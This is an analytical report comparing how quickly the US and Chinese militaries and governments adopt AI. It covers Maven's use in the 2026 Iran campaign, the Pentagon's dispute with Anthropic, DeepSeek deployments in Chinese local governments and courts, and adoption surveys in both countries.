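The best-documented recent use of AI in war was in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Mazol linked the jump in Maven's users to the campaign. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had already helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

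"Helped" could mean anything from finding a missile launcher in a satellite image to merely displaying one that an analyst had already found. Stanley did not say how many of the 13,000 targets the software had found itself, how often officers had rejected its suggestions, or how many strikes had hit the wrong target. He also runs the office responsible for AI, so he has a reason to describe the results favourably.

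Older figures suggest that Maven's main benefit was speed. In a 2024 study, CSET reported that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But according to figures Bloomberg published the same year, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so only about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but commanders who trust it too much could still make mistakes faster.

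### Why critics call the Pentagon slow

Much of the criticism comes from the Pentagon's own leaders. Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering, said that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the new drone command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology.

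The budget process is one cause of delay. The Pentagon starts planning each year's spending about two years before the money arrives, and reasoning models had existed for less time than that when R1 came out. If Congress then misses its deadline, temporary funding laws generally prevent the military from starting new programmes. An office can get round this by using money it already has, as Maven's managers often did, but such money is harder to rely on for a large system.

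Security approvals cause shorter delays. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network, and one office may repeat checks that another has already done. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil only "after months of security testing". Some of this delay is useful, because a flaw in a service that holds travel plans, personnel files and supply records for three million people would be valuable to Chinese intelligence.

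The testing rules for weapons are stricter. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These rules cover weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so they don't explain the wait for chatbots. They also don't explain Replicator's shortfall well, because the program had problems with manufacturing and control software.

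The department is also short of secure data centres and usable data, and these shortages are harder to fix by changing rules. Mazol said that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and it was asking Congress to pay for secure ones under a programme called AI Arsenal. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told its branches to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days. A May 2021 memo had already required such catalogues.

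The strategy also set a target for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth's AI office must report each month on how quickly the most important projects are moving. Officials who refuse a request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

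The complaints about slowness are credible because the delays are on record, but the people making them have reason to emphasise the problems that their own proposals would solve. Hegseth wants new legal powers for the drone command, Mazol wants money for data centres, and technology companies want contracts.

### Did the Pentagon meet its 30-day target?

ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had said in December 2025 that both would follow Gemini "soon". The nine-month wait was the time it took to bring in new suppliers. The target runs from the release of a new model, so the Pentagon could have met it for ChatGPT if the version that arrived in August was only a few weeks old.

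Updates should be faster now that the suppliers have approval. Checking this would require each model's public release date and the date it reached each military network. Classified networks matter most for combat, and Mazol said in September that the Pentagon still planned to deploy the leading models across its secret and top-secret networks.

Access also means less if the tools are limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official who asked not to be named said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. Other staff evidently can build agents of some kind, since they had made 100,000 of them and military trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July, but these agents may be little more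 than saved instructions for repeated tasks. One person's estimate of a twelvefold difference proves little about three million people, but it shows how a service can have many users and still be weak.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

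Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon says that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither settles whether the government could punish Anthropic as well as stop buying from it.

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, but her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation and rejected the retaliation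 claim (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

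The dispute delayed access to Anthropic's models and perhaps to some others. Officials had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil and never did. In June federal agencies wanted to use Mythos but had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The Pentagon also had to replace a model already in its classified systems. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of this work had moved to other models. The 180 days had run out on 2 September, so the Pentagon missed its own deadline unless it had granted exceptions.

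However, the dispute doesn't explain why ChatGPT and Grok arrived so late, because Anthropic's terms had no bearing on their security tests. It also didn't stop Maven from doubling its users in the same months. Michael says that Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster, though he is unlikely to praise a product his department banned. The Pentagon has clearly lost the option of using Anthropic's models when they are the best available, as Claude Fable 5.2 was on Epoch AI's index in November.

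Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because the supplier could fall behind. Only a few American companies can build frontier models, so losing one as a supplier is a serious setback. The Pentagon could avoid this risk by downloading American open-weight models, as the PLA does with Chinese ones, but the American ones are weaker than the closed models the Pentagon buys.

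### How much of the lead does a delay use up?

If the best Chinese models are months behind, the American military can afford to be somewhat slower than the PLA and still have better models. Measured in months:

American advantage = capability lag + PLA's delay − Pentagon's delay

Each delay is the time between a model's public release and its regular use by troops. The table assumes a capability lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average since 2023, and uses invented delays for the PLA:

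| Pentagon's delay | PLA's delay | Who has the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (the official target) | None | United States, by 6 months |
| 9 months (as long as the wait for ChatGPT) | None | China, by 2 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | United States, by 4 months |

If the Pentagon met its target, it would keep almost the whole lead. With a nine-month delay, it would keep an advantage only if the PLA took more than two months. The real American delay is probably shorter than nine months for most users, since they had Gemini while they waited for ChatGPT. The PLA probably has some delay too, because its units also need hardware, security checks and training. The calculation applies to language models, not to drones, where the number of working machines may matter more than the age of the software.

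### Like with like

The public figures allow only a partial comparison:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a model's release to military access | A 30-day target, which nobody has shown the Pentagon to be meeting regularly | Units could download DeepSeek's R1 on the day of release, and Reuters found twelve tenders indicating its makers' models within nine months |
| Number of users | 1.7 million on GenAI.mil and over 100,000 on Maven | CSET and Reuters counted purchases and research papers, which do not show the number of users |
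| Use in combat | Iraq and Syria in 2024, Iran in 2026 | None against another military, since the PLA has not fought a war in decades |
| Autonomous vehicles | Hundreds from Replicator by August 2025, besides those from other programmes | Several types on parade in September 2025, with no indication of how many are in service |

The tenders show how soon PLA units wanted DeepSeek, while the American figures count people who already had a chatbot. The United States would look faster than it does in the table if the comparison used American requests instead. Counting only Chinese systems confirmed to be in regular use could make China look slower than it is, because the PLA is secretive.

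People who think China adopts military AI faster point to the close ties between its government and its companies. China's military-civil fusion policy brings private firms into PLA work, and a Chinese AI company has little room to refuse the military the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. These ties could plausibly help China buy AI faster, but they do not establish that Chinese soldiers receive working systems sooner. Some of the PLA's obstacles, such as scarce data and corruption in procurement, are at least as serious as the Pentagon's.

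The American military, like China's, has close ties to AI companies. Palantir supplies the Pentagon's main targeting system, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies supply its chatbots. American firms can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did, but other companies took over most of Anthropic's classified work within six months.

The argument that the United States is ahead is based on its use of military AI at scale and in war. Soldiers who use a system under pressure find faults that would not show up in an exercise, and Stanley said that American commanders had rebuilt their procedures around Maven. The PLA also appears to take Maven seriously. Its news site, 中国军网, published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military is using the Maven system to drive an intelligent transformation"), although military media often have a reason to play up a rival's progress.

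American forces' experience with Maven in Iran may not transfer well to a war with China. Maven needs satellites, data links and command posts, which the PLA plans to attack and is far better equipped than Iran to hit. The experience would help only if American forces had also practised working with the system degraded or switched off.

### Buying, fielding and using AI well

A military can choose products quickly and still field too few of them. In its Replicator program, the Pentagon picked drones and began deliveries within nine months, but the factories and software were not ready to handle thousands of them. Many of the PLA's small AI contracts could also lead to too few systems in the field.

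GenAI.mil has the opposite problem. The Pentagon gave three million people access almost at once, and most have tried it, but only about one in six uses generative AI nearly every day. That share doesn't need to reach 100%, because some people need it less than others. A better measure would be whether the daily users finish their work sooner or make fewer mistakes, and the same test would apply to a PLA unit that installs DeepSeek.

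The military already uses Maven regularly, but using it well in a long war also requires ammunition, spare parts and transport. Stanley asked whether American supply chains could support strikes at the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years, and admitted that the military was not good at connecting its supply data. When software finds targets faster, the military uses up missiles faster. In a war with China, which has a much larger manufacturing base, the American advantage in targeting could shrink as stocks ran down.

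## Do Chinese government bodies adopt AI faster than American ones?

Chinese local governments installed DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release, and Chinese police and prosecutors appear to rely on AI more heavily than American ones. It is much less clear whether Chinese officials use AI for more of their ordinary work. China's central government sets targets and local officials announce successes, while the US government requires its agencies to list what they are doing or planning, so the two countries' records measure different things.

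### China's national targets

China's main plan for spreading AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), usually called "AI Plus". It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

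The plan doesn't say what these target percentages are a share of, so they can't be read as the share of companies or offices that will use AI. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so China could get much of the way to 70% through ordinary phone sales. For government itself, the plan sets no numerical target, only the aim that AI's role in public governance should be "significantly enhanced" by 2027.

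The manufacturing package of January 2026 is more specific. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets targets for 2027 that include three to five general-purpose models in deep industrial use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications for other firms to copy. Large state-owned companies are supposed to go first. The package also encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for compute and models.

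Provinces then set their own targets. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026) sets a target of about 100 agents and about 100 datasets by 2027. The national plan's target for the whole country is the same number of datasets, so either Jiangsu is extremely ambitious or the two governments count datasets differently. Targets like these also reward production more than results, because an agent that a factory installs and ignores counts as much as one that halves its defects.

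### DeepSeek in Shenzhen's government offices

Local governments had started adopting AI well before AI Plus. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that a Chinese think tank counted at least 72 that had deployed DeepSeek by March 2025, six weeks after R1 came out. If all 72 were provinces or large cities, they would make up about a fifth of the governments at those levels.

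Shenzhen was the first city to announce that it was using DeepSeek in government services, according to the city's website, Shenzhen Government Online. In early February 2025, its Longgang district connected R1 to the systems that more than 20,000 civil servants use. On 18 February, 29 days after R1's release, Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", software assistants built on DeepSeek.

Futian launched a second version in March 2026, based on the open-source agent OpenClaw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes two of its uses. When someone applies to change a health permit, the system downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives an official an assessment within minutes. This used to take up to a working day. The system also sorts public complaints, looks for their causes and suggests improvements based on what other large cities do, which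 used to take staff up to a month.

These figures come from the district and its supplier, and neither has an interest in publicising failures. China Daily earlier reported that the first version had cut review times by 90% with error rates below 5%. An error rate just under 5% may be acceptable if an official checks every review, as Futian says happens, but the checking would use up some of the time saved. It would also help to know how often officials made mistakes before the system was introduced.

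### Did officials use what they bought?

Many public bodies got DeepSeek by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looked at this market in mid-2025 in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, using interviews by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Sellers said that enquiries fell after April from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Only one leading supplier reported repeat sales, of two machines to a research institute.

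Ding concludes that many of the first buyers, mainly local governments and state-owned companies, wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek. Suppliers sometimes announced a finished product before adapting it to the customer's needs. A machine might serve too few users at once for a large hospital, and small hospitals often had computer systems too old to connect to it.

Weak sales don't prove that officials stopped using the machines they had. An office with one server may not need a second, and others can reach DeepSeek through a government cloud. Ding's evidence also predates agents like Futian's. It is still a better guide to adoption than the announcements, because the complaints came from people trying to sell the machines, who had little reason to understate demand.

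Beijing evidently saw a risk of waste too. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025) warned departments against "digital formalism", including duplicate systems and "forced or ineffective usage". Under the guidelines, counties should normally use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Sharing could also ease the compute shortage that Thome describes as a bottleneck in many parts of the country. The guidelines don't indicate how common the waste was, but such detailed warnings suggest that officials had seen it.

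### Courts and police

China has gone further than any other country in bringing AI into criminal justice, according to *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian think tank ASPI. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told every court to develop an AI system by 2025. The Shenzhen court's system covers 85 steps, from filing a case to drafting the judgment. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports the court's claim that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 the year before. The court built the system and plans to introduce it in dozens more cities, so it has a reason to credit AI with the whole increase. Simpler cases or longer hours could also have contributed.

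Faster judgments may not be better. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges in the Shenzhen court decide first, have the model write the reasoning, and then revise the text. Liu and Li warn that generating arguments for whatever the judge already thinks could reinforce mistakes and biases. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed results. The president of the Supreme People's Court said in March 2026 that AI must remain in an assisting role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

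Software that only makes recommendations can still put pressure on the officials who use it. ASPI describes software in Shanghai that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the software recommends must explain why and complete an approval form. Defence lawyers in the city receive no information about the data, methods or accuracy of the 206 System, the main case-handling system, so they can hardly challenge its recommendations.

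Much of the AI that Chinese police use is older than ChatGPT. Police forces began buying facial recognition in the 2010s, and by 2021 the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Language models are a recent addition. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain was using R1 to help process data, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. China's advantage in surveillance therefore has little to do with how its language models compare with American ones.

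ASPI considers these uses of generative AI to be at an early stage. It warns that officials and suppliers have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities it describes may be propaganda. This caution makes the study more credible, because one of its funders, the Human Rights Foundation (2025), campaigns against authoritarian governments and presented the findings as evidence of repression.

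Quick adoption can also mean that nobody can stop a faulty system. Early versions of the software that police in Xinjiang used to track Uyghurs wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and officers had orders to follow its classifications without question. In a country with independent courts, those people could have sued, and their lawsuits might have delayed or ended the system.

### What American agencies report

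US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The current requirement comes from an April 2025 White House memo, M-25-21, which the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites as the basis for its list. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to favour American AI products and avoid depending on one supplier.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced introductory offers for commercial AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged agencies $1, and Google charged 47 cents. Agencies could sign up without the usual wait for funding, but because the prices were so low, signing up is very weak evidence of how much an agency's staff use the product.

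The lists have grown quickly, although sources disagree about the 2024 total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757, while PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133. The 2023 figure below is approximate and comes from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which says the 2025 total was five times as high.

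| Year | AI uses listed | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 700 | Fivefold |
| 2024 | 1,757 or 2,133 | 105% or 69% |
| 2025 | 3,611 | – |

Clearer instructions and more agencies taking part explain only some of this growth. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's auditors, found that listed uses at the same 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

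Only 1,818 of the 3,611 federal AI uses had reached at least the pilot stage, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or earlier, which leaves at most about 1,500 in full operation. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, criticise the lack of transparency about what agencies plan to hand over to AI.

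Brookings blames slow adoption on a cautious culture, a shortage of technical staff and, as at the Pentagon, slow budgeting. Since the start of 2025, the US government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Agencies listed 445 "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for an important decision. Despite the cautious culture, they had not provided some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of those already in operation.

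American police are also using more AI. The Justice Department listed 315 uses for 2025, of which 188 were active, and the FBI doubled its number of uses in a year, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The department withheld some entries. More importantly, the federal lists don't cover cities, counties and states, which employ most American police officers.

### Comparing the two governments

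The count of 72 Chinese governments cannot be compared with the count of 3,611 American uses. A Chinese "deployment" might serve 20,000 civil servants or sit unused, and an American "use" might be a chatbot for a whole department or a tool for a single laboratory. The Chinese count also covers local governments, while the American one covers federal agencies, excluding the Pentagon and the intelligence services.

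The closest Chinese equivalent to an American inventory is a list from the Xiamen City Data Administration. Most of its entries concern routine tasks such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments. Several, mostly from district governments, involve predictive policing or adding AI to camera and drone surveillance. Apart from those, the list resembles what American agencies report, but it covers only one city and includes uses that officials only hoped to adopt.

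In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran about 3,000 documents from ten official Chinese and American sources through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost none of the text from 2021. In early 2026, it flagged an average of 7% of the text from the Chinese sources and 5% from the American ones. The margins of error overlap almost entirely (2% to 12% for China and 1% to 11% for the US), so the study doesn't show that either government is ahead.

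In China, the bodies with the highest shares of apparent AI writing included the internet regulator (13%) and the science ministry (11%), both of which make AI policy. In the United States, the highest shares were in an army journal and in news from the Pentagon's research agency, while releases from the White House science office showed no sign of AI writing. Chinese policy officials may therefore have taken up chatbots sooner than their American counterparts. But Pangram has had little independent testing in Chinese, and the company helped fund the study. The sample also excludes local governments, which were the ones that rushed to install DeepSeek.

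Pressure from the central government probably makes Chinese offices install AI faster than American ones. A mayor who knows that Beijing wants AI in government has good reason to announce a system within weeks, while an American agency head may wait for a budget and a security review. But the mayor gets credit for the announcement whether or not anyone uses the system, so services may not improve faster.

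### Use by companies and the public

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to official figures in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). But Microsoft estimates that a much higher share of Americans than Chinese use AI.

Microsoft's 2025 estimate that 15.4% of working-age Chinese people, or roughly 150 million, use generative AI is almost certainly too low. TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reports that Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85.4% in a year, which implies about 270 million in May 2025. Some of those users were children or pensioners, and some people may have been counted twice, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who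 use generative AI* (2026) also notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China.

American surveys also give higher figures than Microsoft does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41% of respondents were using generative AI for work by November 2025. The figures come from different questions and populations, so it is hard to say whether the American or Chinese public uses AI more. But the claim that Americans are far ahead rests on a weak estimate.

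Business figures are also hard to compare. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In China, more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using it by June 2026, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) ("China has more than 700 million generative AI users as of the first half of this year"). The American figure gives small and large firms equal weight, while the Chinese one excludes small firms.

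*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting American firms by their number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, about the same as the Chinese figure. But this compares all American industries with Chinese manufacturing alone. Since AI use in the United States is highest in knowledge-intensive work, Chinese factories may well be ahead of American ones.

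Measured adoption also depends on how a survey words its questions. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 began asking about use in any business function. A bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write advertisements could answer no to the first question but yes to the second. Chinese state media sometimes report figures from a flattering sample. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported that AI agents covered over 70% of business activities in "pioneer-level" smart factories, which are by definition the most advanced in the country.

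### Does wide use matter more than the best model?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that using a technology widely matters more than making the initial breakthroughs. Technologies that many industries can use, such as electricity, change the balance of power as they spread over decades, and the country that benefits most may not be the one that made the breakthroughs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States gained more economically because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who brought new machine tools into one industry after another.

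If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in the best model matters little compared with the years it takes hospitals, factories and ministries to reorganise their work around AI. This need not favour China, because Ding doubts that the country is good at spreading technology through its economy. The market for DeepSeek machines fits his view. Sales depended heavily on suppliers' personal connections with state buyers, who gave little thought to whether the machines were worth the money. Chinese companies are also reluctant to pay for software, which makes it harder for specialised suppliers to survive.

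People who put more weight on the best model can reply that some tasks require a minimum level of ability. For example, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage of the joint British and American exploit test, and installing it in more offices would not have changed that. Scientific discovery may be similar, and so may AI research, where the best model could help its owner build the next one.

Ding's argument fits most government work better, because checking a health permit doesn't require a frontier model. The reply is more persuasive for hacking and research, where a few months' lead could let one side find a weakness or make a discovery first. But the reply also assumes that the leader uses that lead, and an American agency that takes nine months to approve a model would lose most of the benefit.

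Wide use also requires compute, so the shortage that holds back China's best models could limit how much its officials and factories use the models they already have.
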